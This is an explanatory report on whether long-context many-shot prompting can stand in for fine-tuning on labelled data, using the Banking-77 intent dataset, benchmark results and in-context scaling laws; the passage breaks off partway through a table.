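# Can long context windows replace task-specific training data for language models?

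## What changes when examples go into the prompt instead of a training run?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. People who want a model to do a particular job often have solved examples, such as emails marked with the right department or conversations with their summaries. They can train the model further on these examples, which changes its weights. Or they can paste the examples into the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, without changing the weights.

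For years, a prompt could hold only a few examples, so anyone who wanted to use thousands had to train a model on them. The leading models now accept about a million tokens at once, more than many complete training sets contain, so developers can often choose between putting the same examples in the prompt and training on them.

### One task, done both ways

Researchers have tested both methods on sorting a bank's incoming questions, so that task makes a good running example. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) released Banking-77, a set of 13,083 customer questions, each labelled with one of 77 "intents". The intents are similar. A question about why a top-up didn't go through belongs under "failed top-up", while one about a top-up that seemed complete before the money disappeared belongs under "reverted top-up". Keywords can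 also mislead. For example, a question from someone who has found a lost card and wants to use it again belongs under "link to existing card". The training set contains 10,003 of the questions, and the rest are used for testing.

Before a model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, which can be single characters, short words or pieces of longer words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters long, and 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the answer.

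A demonstration, or shot, is one solved example placed in the prompt. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) put each customer query on one line and its intent on the next, with a divider between pairs. One pair matches "My physical card is not working" with the intent "card not working". The prompt ends with a new query and a blank for its intent, which the model fills in. The prompt doesn't explain the task, so the model has to rely on the pattern in the demonstrations and what it learned in its original training. Researchers call this in-context learning, or many-shot prompting when there are hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

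Fine-tuning uses the same pairs to change the model's weights. The model predicts an intent for a training question, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this batch by batch, usually going through the whole set several times. Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a Google model with 340 million weights, with five passes over the full training set, and with 50 passes when they used only ten examples per intent. After training, the bank sends the model only the new question, without the examples.

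A little notation makes the difference exact. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $x'$ for the new question and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ for the $k$ labelled examples. In-context learning computes

$$y = \mathrm{LM}_{\theta}\big(x' \mid (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)\big)$$

and fine-tuning computes

$$y = \mathrm{LM}_{\theta'}(x'),$$

where $\theta'$ is what $\theta$ became after training on those $k$ pairs.

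If the bank adds a 78th category, a prompt needs only a few more lines of text, while a fine-tuned model needs another training run. One unmodified model can also serve both the bank and an insurer with different prompts. However, the model has to take the demonstrations into account for every query, even if it stores and reuses the intermediate results of reading them (the KV cache). A prompted model can also name a category that does not exist. Bertsch and colleagues prevented this by restricting its output to valid labels, which they say is generally not possible with models available only through a company's interface. Their fine-tuned model could not make this error because its final layer had one output per category.

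Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive for a large model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common cheap alternative. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W$ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

and training changes only $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ sets how thin they are, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. Suppose $W$ is 4,096 numbers on a side, a typical size in a model with 7 billion weights. It then holds 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, the setting Bertsch and colleagues chose, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The saving has a price: a product of such thin matrices can express only a restricted range of changes to $W$. A result against LoRA is therefore not automatically a result against full fine-tuning.

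The simplest form of prompting draws demonstrations at random and uses the same ones for every query. With retrieved demonstrations, a search program picks the labelled examples that most resemble the query, so a question about a top-up appears alongside other top-up questions. Bertsch and colleagues did this with BM25, a formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. They removed very common words first, and when too few examples shared any word with the query, they filled the remaining places with random examples. Retrieval can keep the prompt short, but the model has to read a new set of demonstrations for each query.

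Not everyone can choose between the two methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for one of the strongest models of 2026, lists fine-tuning as "Not supported". The company is also winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the platform lost access to training on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Anyone can still fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. The restrictions also affect research, because comparing prompting with fine-tuning on the same model requires a model that permits both. Many of the controlled comparisons use open models from 2023 to 2025 with 7 to 27 billion weights, which are far behind today's best models.

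### Three claims about replacing training data

People who say a long context window can "replace training data" may mean any of three things, and the bank would save something different in each case.

People who say long context can replace training data may mean that the same examples can move from the training run into the prompt. The bank still pays people to label 10,003 questions, but it avoids the training run and doesn't have to store and maintain a specialised model. Google's developer guide *Long context* makes a claim of this kind when it reports that many-shot prompting has performed similarly to models fine-tuned for a specific task. This doesn't mean a bank can stop labelling. The saving can also be small. When Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on ten examples per intent, training and evaluation together took 567 seconds on one of Google's specialised processors. The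 saving is larger for a model hundreds of times the size.

A stronger claim is that a prompt needs fewer examples than training does. This is a claim about sample efficiency, meaning how much performance a method gains from a given number of examples, and a single score cannot establish it. The fine-tuned BERT models show why:

| Labelled examples | Accuracy of fine-tuned BERT on Banking-77 |
|---|---|
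| 770 (10 per intent) | 83.4% |
| 2,310 (30 per intent) | 90.0% |
| 10,003 (full training set) | 93.7% |

The last 7,700 or so examples added only 3.6 points. So if a prompted model reached 90% with 2,310 demonstrations, someone could announce that it came close to full fine-tuning on less than a quarter of the data, and yet fine-tuning BERT, a model from 2018, on those same 2,310 examples would have done equally well. (The top of the scale is also a little uncertain: Bertsch and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the accuracy of some of the dataset's labels.)

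The number of labelled examples needed depends on the model too. Casanueva and colleagues also tried two smaller models pretrained on conversations, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small classifier on their combined output. With the same 770 examples, the classifier scored 85.2%, 1.8 points above BERT. Better pretraining reduces the need for labelled examples whichever method is used afterwards. Comparing a prompted 2026 model with a fine-tuned BERT therefore mixes the benefit of prompting with eight years of progress in the models.

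When demonstrations are retrieved, counting only those in the prompt also understates how much labelled data was needed. If the search program chose ten demonstrations from 10,003 labelled questions, the bank had to label all 10,003. Bertsch and colleagues point this out about their own graphs, which plot retrieval results by the number of examples in the prompt.

The most ambitious claim is that a manual, a set of rules, unlabelled text, or just a clear description of the task can replace labelled examples. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind on a related dataset, which also has 77 banking intents and covers Wolof, a West African language, as well as French and English. The prompt contains a list of the intents and instructions to reason about what the customer is trying to do and then choose a label from the list, but no solved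 examples. This can work to the extent that the category names are self-explanatory, like "card not working". It should work less well for a bank with internal category names like "tier 2 exception", which mean nothing to an outsider.

Other cases combine labelled examples with other material. Google's guide describes the best-known one. Given a 500-page reference grammar, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of translated sentences, a Gemini model translated from English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. The sentence pairs are a small labelled training set, and the headline result does not separate their contribution from that of the grammar and dictionary. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), from KAIST and Google DeepMind, used a model to write more examples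 where there were too few real ones to fill the window. Filtering out the poor ones and adding the rest to the prompt improved performance by 5%. The model was given real examples to work from, so the method still needed a small labelled set.

Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the others. If a prompt with all 10,003 examples matches a fine-tuned model, the bank still does not know whether 500 would have been enough, and if 500 are enough, it does not know whether it needed any. *RuleChef* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model, scored over 98% on Banking-77 questions when prompted without a training run. The test used 200 questions from only 25 of the 77 categories, so the score is not comparable to BERT's 93.7% and does not measure how many labels a prompt saves.

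Whichever claim is true, the bank still has to label some data. The Wolof evaluation put no solved examples in its prompt, but it used 500 labelled questions to measure how well the prompt worked.

### How much fits

A whole training set can go into the prompt only if it fits in the context window. Its total length is the number of examples multiplied by their average length. Bertsch and colleagues report both figures for each of their datasets. Their average includes each example's label and formatting but leaves out the longest 1% of examples.

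| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Tokens per example | Whole set, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Sort questions into 6 types | 5,452 | 22.7 | 124,000 |
| Banking-77 | Sort bank queries into 77 intents | 10,003 | 27.4 | 274,000 |
| Clinic-150 | Sort requests into 151 intents | 15,250 | 22.3 | 340,000 |
| NLU | Sort requests into 68 intents | 19,286 | 20.7 | 399,000 |
| SAMSum | Summarise text-message conversations | 14,732 | 167.9 | 2,474,000 |

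GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known in 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens. That window could hold 73 Banking-77 demonstrations, fewer than one per category.

At the end of 2026, the leading developers all offer context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same total for the company's latest top model and its cheaper everyday one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million tokens for that model, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2. The window also depends on the product. For Anthropic's chat service, *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 but 500,000 for several older models. Google's guide describes windows of 1 million tokens or more for many Gemini models,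 and Google DeepMind's July 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, lists up to 1 million for that model.

All of Banking-77 therefore fits into a single prompt for GPT-6 Astra and takes up about 30% of the permitted input. That estimate may be somewhat low, because Bertsch and colleagues also report that 838 Banking-77 demonstrations filled a 32,000-token window, which implies about 39 tokens each and 390,000 for the set. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens, but the dataset would still fit easily.

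Only about 5,500 of SAMSum's 14,732 examples, a little over a third, would fit in the same prompt. The full set would not fit even in the 2-million-token window that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had in 2024. SAMSum's examples are longer because each contains a whole conversation and its summary, whereas each example in the sorting tasks is one short question and a label. Even fewer examples would fit if they were longer documents. If each were a 5,000-token contract, GPT-6 Astra could take 184.

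These figures are upper limits on what a prompt can hold. A model's effective context, the length up to which added text still improves its answers, is often shorter than its window. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* tested Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and found that accuracy generally rose with more examples, then levelled off, and began to fall as the prompt approached the limit of the window.

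## How does performance change as more examples are added to the prompt?

Accuracy usually rises steeply over the first few hundred examples and then levels off, often long before the context window is full. The level it reaches depends on the task, the model and the choice of examples.

Some of the most detailed curves come from Bertsch and colleagues. They used one summarising task, SAMSum, and five sorting tasks, which were the four described above plus TREC-fine, which sorts the TREC questions into 50 narrower types. They tested small models from 2023 and 2024: three versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion weights and windows of roughly 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, plus Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each task they shuffled the training set ten times, took the first examples from each shuffle as demonstrations, and averaged the scores on 250 test questions. With so few test questions,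 a gap of a point or two may be due to chance.

Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token context window by an average of 36.8 points across the five classification tasks. The largest gain in the study was 50.8 points. The table shows the best accuracy that two versions of Llama-2 reached with randomly chosen examples. The version with the smaller context window could fit 100 to 162 examples, and the one with the larger window could fit 1,750 to 2,000.

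| Task | Labels | Best accuracy, 4,000-token window | Best accuracy, 80,000-token window | Demonstrations that gave 95% of the larger model's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 1,000 |

The last column shows where each curve bends. On Banking-77 the model came within 4.4 points of its best score with 750 demonstrations, so the next 1,000 could add no more than that. (Several groups have fitted formulas to curves of this shape, which the next section takes up.)

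Some of the steepness comes from the starting point. Ten random demonstrations from Clinic-150 cover at most ten of its 151 intents, and the model has to guess the rest from their names. Tasks with more labels should therefore need more demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by randomly deleting half the labels from each dataset. On the 80,000-token Llama-2, the 95% point moved from 43% of the window to 29% on Banking-77 and from 50% to 23% on Clinic-150, but it rose from 25% to 32% on TREC-fine. The number of labels matters, but so does some other property of the task that the study doesn't identify.

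Summarisation improved less, and the total gain was small, although SAMSum scores rose up to at least 250 demonstrations. On a measure that compares each summary with a human-written one, the best score was 79.8 for the 4,000-token Llama-2 and 81.2 for the 80,000-token version.

### Stronger models level off sooner

Bertsch and colleagues also gave between 50 and 3,000 Clinic-150 demonstrations to two much stronger models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Accuracy rose but levelled off early. Part of the rise had little to do with telling intents apart, because the researchers did not restrict these models to valid labels, and the models invented fewer labels as demonstrations were added. Invalid labels kept falling even after accuracy had stopped rising.

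A plain list of the 151 intents, without any demonstrations, might have produced some of that gain. A full context window can't explain the early plateau, because 3,000 Clinic-150 examples at about 22 tokens each come to some 67,000 tokens, roughly half of what Llama 3.1 accepts. More likely, a strong model already understands most of these requests, so the demonstrations mainly show it which labels this dataset uses. This was a single run on one easy task, though, so it provides little evidence about tasks the model doesn't already understand.

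The choice of tasks also makes the curves look better. Bertsch and colleagues left out datasets on which other researchers had found that extra demonstrations did not reliably help. Accuracy on one of these, TacRED, already fell between one and ten demonstrations, and accuracy on another, Discovery, was close to zero at every length tried. They had a reason to exclude such tasks, since a task on which models fail with ten examples reveals little about long prompts in particular. But the rising curves therefore describe tasks on which a few examples already worked.

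### Choosing the examples matters less when there are many

With one example in the prompt, BM25 retrieval beat random selection by 51.5 points on Banking-77, because a random example has only about a 1 in 77 chance of showing the right intent, while one that shares words with the question has a much better chance. With 1,500 examples, the advantage fell to 4.9 points. A random set of that size contains about 19 examples of each intent, and some of them probably resemble the question. With the longest prompts in the study, random selection was never more than 5 points worse than retrieval, and on TREC it was 1.8 points worse.

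That is a good argument for using one fixed random set, because its KV cache can serve every query, but a weaker one for long prompts. On Banking-77, the Llama-2 version with the 4,000-token window reached 93.2% with retrieved demonstrations, while the 80,000-token version reached 88.1% with up to 1,750 random ones. The short retrieved prompt also scored higher on NLU and, by less than two points each, on TREC and TREC-fine. It scored lower only on Clinic-150. So for these small models, a simple search through the labelled data worked about as well as a window twenty times as long, or better.

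How examples are selected seems to matter less for stronger models, even when the prompt is short. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarising, reasoning and classification. It compared random choice with four alternatives, which were picking the examples most similar to the query, picking a deliberately varied set, picking only hard examples, and arranging examples from easy to hard. With 64 examples in the prompt, an alternative beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in 18 of 216 comparisons, or 8%, and some of those wins would be expected by chance at the 95% threshold. The varied sets did best, with six wins in 15 comparisons on classification.

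The researchers suggest that retrieval looked better in the earlier study because its models had short context windows. Window length can't fully explain the difference, since 64 examples would fit in a short window too. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 1.5 Pro depends less on well-chosen examples than a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 does. On Banking-77, Gemini scored 87.8% with random examples and 88.6% with the best selection method.

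The researchers also measured how much of a dataset a random sample covers. They used a separate model to turn each example into a point in space, with similar texts close together, and compared the volume that the sample enclosed with the volume of the full set. In almost every dataset, 64 examples enclosed more than 80% of the full set's volume. Later examples mostly fall within the space that earlier ones cover, however they are selected.

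In classification, the order of demonstrations also matters less as more are added, unless they are sorted by label. Bertsch and colleagues found that reshuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as reshuffling ten. But sorting 1,169 demonstrations by label, so that all examples of one intent stood together, lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points. It therefore helps to shuffle training data exported from a database sorted by category.

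### When there are too few examples

If random examples do nearly as well as chosen ones, the next step is to get more of them. The KAIST and Google DeepMind researchers had a model write 3,000 extra examples per task and kept the better half. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score across 15 datasets rose from 0.574 to 0.601, a gain of 2.7 points, which is the 5% relative improvement mentioned earlier.

Gains varied widely between tasks. The score on a reasoning task about dates rose from 85.4% to 92.7%, while Banking-77 gained about one point. Generated examples helped only as a supplement to the original ones. On all three kinds of task, a prompt with only generated examples did worse than one with only the originals, and the difference was largest in reasoning (61.1% against 65.0%). Performance peaked with less than 3% of the context window in use.

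A few wrong examples seem to do little harm. The same study replaced the outputs of some demonstrations with outputs from others, and performance held up well when less than about a quarter were wrong. Beyond that it fell noticeably, most of all in translation into languages such as Bemba and Ewe, where the model has little prior knowledge and must rely on the prompt.

### Worked solutions follow a different curve

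Most of these demonstrations are a short text and a short answer. A mathematics demonstration can include the whole working, so one geometry example can take about 30 times as many tokens as a Banking-77 question. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 such worked solutions and also repeated the classification tests. Classification improved steadily with more examples, as before. In mathematics, more worked solutions gave unstable and often lower results for models that answer directly, including the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, but models trained to reason at length before answering improved. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.2% to 73.1% when the number of demonstrations increased from 16 to 128, and it used 24% fewer tokens on its own reasoning.

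Two other results were the opposite of those for classification. For both groups of models, the order of the demonstrations mattered more as their number grew. Problems most similar to the one being solved also made worse demonstrations than random or even dissimilar ones. Chung and colleagues explain that two problems can look alike but need different methods, so the solution to a similar-looking problem can lead the model to use the wrong method.

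*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a much larger drop. In a setting where adding demonstrations already lowered accuracy, replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones cut it further, from 68.1% to 26.5%. The paper attributes this to both distraction and length. The retrieved solutions were much longer than the random ones and came from problems that were hard for the model, so the 41.6-point drop doesn't measure the effect of similarity alone.

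### Why curves flatten or fall before the window is full

Performance levels off when new examples add nothing to what the model has already learned, so a plateau does not imply a weakness in the model. A decline is harder to explain, because performance would stay level if the model made no use of the extra examples.

The 2024 Google DeepMind paper that popularised the term "many-shot" apparently found that performance improved substantially with hundreds of demonstrations, but that the best result may not come from the longest prompt. *AdapShot* (2026) cites it for the first finding and *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) for the second.

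Performance in the 18-dataset study generally began to decline once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the window, which is around 500,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many datasets ran out of examples before that point, so the researchers repeated examples to fill the space. Much of the decline therefore shows that extra tokens can hurt when they add no new information, not that new examples do harm. The evidence that new examples can hurt is stronger for summarising, where scores also fell as the number of examples grew large. A quarter of the window isn't a general limit, since Bertsch and colleagues filled the whole window of each small model with short classification examples and saw no significant drop.

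General tests of long prompts help show what goes wrong. In the oldest kind, "needle in a haystack", a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. Models have done well on it for years, but Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* reports that scores on it do not correlate with performance on realistic tasks such as summarising, and that harder artificial tests correlate better.

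RULER, one of those harder tests, has 13 tasks, which add work such as tracking a variable through a text, counting words and combining facts from two passages. NoLiMa removes the words that a question shares with the passage containing its answer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives the example of a question that asks which character has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that someone lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing where the museum is, so the test measures general knowledge as well as reading.

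Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications and so has an interest in long prompts doing badly, tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the question and the needle fixed and varying only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models, including some of the strongest of mid-2025, such as GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question or when the text contained distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't quite answer the question. For example, if the question was about the best writing advice from a classmate, a distractor would give a professor's advice. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer texts.

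A many-shot prompt contains many distractors. When a model classifies a bank customer's message about a failed top-up, for instance, every example labeled "reverted top-up" is similar to the message but has the wrong label. Adding random examples brings in more of these near misses along with more good matches, so a model that confuses the two might not improve with a longer prompt and could even get worse.

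### Finding a passage and using all of them

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), whose scores already look outdated, tested leading models on five tasks. The inputs were up to about 128,000 tokens long, although the models had windows of 300,000 to 10 million. GPT-4.1 had the highest mean score, 0.588. All the models did badly on MRCR, where the best score was 0.256. This task plants several near-identical requests in a long conversation, such as six requests for a riddle about cars, and asks the model to reproduce the reply to a particular one.

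In September 2026, OpenAI reported results on a newer version of MRCR with eight matching passages. The scores aren't on the same scale as the 2025 ones, but the two models tested can be compared with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor, scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3% on the same ranges. For this kind of task, the effective context of the best model now nearly equals its window.

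Models have made less progress on tasks that require them to use everything in the prompt. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with long lists of short texts from classification datasets, the same sort of material as many-shot prompts but without the labels. The questions concern the whole list, such as which label is most common or whether one became more frequent after a certain date, so a model has to classify the texts itself and count. Each text is easy to classify, yet most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The researchers traced the difficulty to finding and combining the information. Some failures were more basic, as when DeepSeek-R1 tried to label the items one by one and ran out of room, and 56% of the responses examined contained no answer.

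Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, ran RULER and the artificial half of Oolong on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Length of text, in tokens | RULER | Oolong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.954 | 0.718 |
| 40,000 | 0.954 | 0.600 |
| 80,000 | 0.954 | 0.539 |
| 160,000 | 0.929 | 0.556 |
| 320,000 | 0.954 | 0.479 |

The samples are small, with 65 RULER problems and 30 Oolong questions at each length, so the fluctuation at 160,000 tokens isn't meaningful. The difference between the two benchmarks is too large to be noise. On RULER, GPT-5.4 did as well at 320,000 tokens as at 10,000. On Oolong it lost a third of its score, and most of that loss came before 80,000 tokens, less than a tenth of its window. GPT-5.4 is several releases behind the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. In GraphWalks, a model must trace connections through a long list of links.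 The website Agentpedia repeats Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5 on this test, which are 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The graph also gets bigger as the text gets longer, so length alone may not explain the drop.

Classifying a single bank question looks more like MRCR than like Oolong, because the model needs only the handful of demonstrations that resemble the question and can ignore thousands of others. If that is right, the best models of 2026 should no longer struggle with a long Banking-77 prompt, and any plateau would come from further examples adding no new information. A task whose rule can be inferred only from many examples is closer to Oolong, and a longer prompt may stop helping much earlier. *AdapShot* cites a benchmark that separates these two kinds of task. Models handled 64,000 tokens when they needed only the similar demonstrations, but some got worse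 at 16,000 when they needed all of them.

Splitting up the text is one way around the problem. Sandlund trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to divide a long text among copies of itself, each handling at most 8,000 tokens, and to combine their counts. It scored 0.470 on Oolong at 320,000 tokens, about the same as GPT-5.4, which was given the entire text.

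## Does a scaling law predict the gain from more context?

Suppose the bank has labelled 50 questions and is deciding whether to pay for 5,000. If accuracy followed a known formula, the bank could test a few short prompts and calculate the accuracy of longer ones. A scaling law is such a formula, fitted to measurements of a model's performance at several amounts of some input, such as training data or computing power. Several groups have fitted scaling laws to the number of examples or tokens in a prompt. Their equations describe the measured curves fairly well, but equations that fit about equally well can give very different predictions for prompts many times longer than the ones measured.

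### Power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), one of the papers that introduced scaling laws to the field, measured loss at each position in texts of 1,024 tokens. Loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. For a model of fixed size, loss fell roughly as a power law in the position, so later tokens, which have more context before them, were easier to predict. Larger models also improved faster over the first tokens.

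These were ordinary texts. For a prompt made of demonstrations, a power law has the form

$$E(n) = s\,n^{-\gamma} + f$$

where $E$ is the error, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $f$ is a floor that no number of demonstrations can get below. $s$ is the part of the error above that floor when there is one demonstration, and $\gamma$ sets how fast that part shrinks. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies it by $2^{-\gamma}$, whether the doubling is from 5 to 10 or from 5,000 to 10,000. Equal steps of improvement therefore cost more and more examples.

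Some of the cleanest evidence comes from number sequences generated by known rules, because a model's probabilities for the next value can be compared with the true ones. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on series of about 1,000 steps from systems such as a four-state random process and a chaotic model of population growth with added noise. In most systems, the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones shrank roughly as a power law in the number of steps. It did not follow this pattern for Brownian motion, in which a value drifts without settling into a stable range. Simple statistical models fitted to the same data had similar curves, so the pattern may have less to do with language models than with how much anyone can learn about a random process from $n$ observations.

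Power laws also appear in models that generate video. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 an invented recolouring task, in which a fixed rule swaps and shifts the red, green and blue values of an image. The prompt stated the rule in words and included up to ten before-and-after image pairs. From one pair to ten, each doubling of the number of pairs cut the error by 5.9%, and the fitted power law explained 86% of the variance.

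That rate is slow. A thousandfold increase in examples is about ten doublings, which leaves

$$0.941^{10} \approx 0.54$$

or 54% of the error. Halving the error would take about 2,700 times as many examples. For comparison, when the training set of the fine-tuned BERT model grew from 770 bank questions to 2,310, its error fell from 16.6% to 10.0%, which works out at 27% per doubling. The two tasks have little in common, but the contrast shows how much depends on the exponent.

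The thousandfold figure also assumes that the same line continues far beyond ten examples and that the floor is zero. The table compares the fitted curve with an invented one whose floor is half the starting error. Both start at 100% with one example, and the invented curve is set to match the fitted one at ten examples.

| Examples | Error left, no floor | Error left, floor at 50% |
|---|---|---|
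| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 91% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 1,024 | 54% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 53% |

No realistic experiment with one to ten examples could distinguish these two curves, but at a million examples, one predicts almost twice as much error as the other.

The fit also leaves out the gain from the first example, which is often the largest. With only the written rule, Omni did about as badly on the recolouring task as if it had left the image unchanged. On other tasks the curve had a different shape. When the model had to predict where a rolling ball would land, error was lowest with two or three examples and then rose, which a power law of this form cannot reproduce. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes blends scenes from several examples, and that fitting more examples into one frame leaves fewer pixels for each.

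### A law derived from Bayes' theorem

A power law describes a curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, began with a hypothesis about what demonstrations do. Suppose a model already knows many tasks and is unsure which one the prompt calls for. Each demonstration is then a piece of evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating on it. The probability of a correct next example after $n$ demonstrations becomes

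$$p(n) = q_n P^+ + (1-q_n)\,P^-, \qquad \frac{q_n}{1-q_n} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

Here $q_n$ is the probability the model gives to the right task after $n$ demonstrations. $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the probabilities it gives to the right task and to the wrong ones before any demonstrations. $P^+$ is the model's probability of a correct example given the right task, and $P^-$ is its probability given a wrong one. $K$ measures how much the model learns from each demonstration. In the second equation, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the right task by $(P^+/P^-)^K$.

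In an invented example with $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.3$, $K = 1$ and a 1% initial probability for the right task, each demonstration triples the odds of that task. The probability of a correct answer is 31% with no demonstrations, 35% with two, 57% with four and 89% with eight. It never passes 90%, because demonstrations raise the probability of the right task but not the model's accuracy on it. Halving $K$ would double the number of demonstrations needed to reach each level.

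Unlike a power law, this formula allows improvement to start slowly, speed up and then stop, after which thousands more examples would add nothing. If the formula is right, long prompts help a model recognise a task it already knows but can't replace training on an unfamiliar task.

Arora and colleagues compared their formula with a power law and two variants: a bounded power law, which stays finite at zero examples, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when the number of examples is on a logarithmic scale. They used small models trained from scratch on artificial sequences, and seven models from the Gemma and Llama families with 1 to 405 billion weights. The errors below are typical errors divided by the average measured value, so 0.16 means about 16%.

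| Formula | Small models, fit to whole curve | Small models, prediction from first 5% of curve | Real models, fit to curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian formula did best in the middle column, which is closest to the bank's problem. But those results came from toy models trained on sequences from five random processes, which is very nearly the situation the formula assumes. On real models, most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also dropped the last tenth of each context window because many models got worse there, so the fits cover only the part of the curve that these formulas could describe. They say the results don't prove that language models are Bayesian learners, since formulas with no such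 theory behind them fit equally well.

### A law that includes training compute

The formulas so far treat each model separately. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, tried to cover different models and prompt lengths with one equation. They made or obtained variants of the 7- and 13-billion-weight Llama-2 models with windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, for 12 models in total. They tested these on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation into English from five languages, with up to 511 demonstrations. They posed each of 6,550 questions with ten different numbers of demonstrations, which gave 65,500 test instances.

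Their equation multiplies three terms:

$$P = \left[1-e^{-A(C/C_c)^{\alpha}}\right] \times \left[1-e^{-B(t/t_c)^{\beta}}\right] \times \sigma(w-t)$$

$P$ is the score, between 0 and 1. $C$ is the number of computing operations used to train the model, $t$ is the length of the prompt in tokens, and $w$ is the size of the window. The other six letters, $A$, $C_c$, $\alpha$, $B$, $t_c$ and $\beta$, are numbers fitted separately for each task. The first two terms rise towards 1 and level off. The third is a penalty, close to 1 while the prompt fits in the window and close to 0 once it overruns. (The paper prints the difference as $t-w$, which with the usual meaning of $\sigma$ would punish the prompts that fit, so the order is reversed here.)

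The average prediction error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation. Translation scores are on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation. Without the penalty, the average error for arithmetic rose to 0.029, mainly because the equation predicted normal scores for prompts that were too long to fit.

What does the equation imply for someone deciding how many examples to collect? For arithmetic the fitted values are $B = 62.24$, $t_c = 130{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.56$. For translation they are 31.82, 300 and 2.97. The equation counts tokens, so the number of demonstrations has to be converted first. From the average lengths that Montgomery and colleagues report, a demonstration takes roughly 76 tokens in both tasks. Ten arithmetic demonstrations are then 760 tokens, and the context term is

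$$1-e^{-62.24\,(760/130{,}000)^{0.56}} = 1-e^{-3.50} \approx 0.970$$

| Demonstrations | Tokens | Context term, arithmetic | Context term, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 760 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
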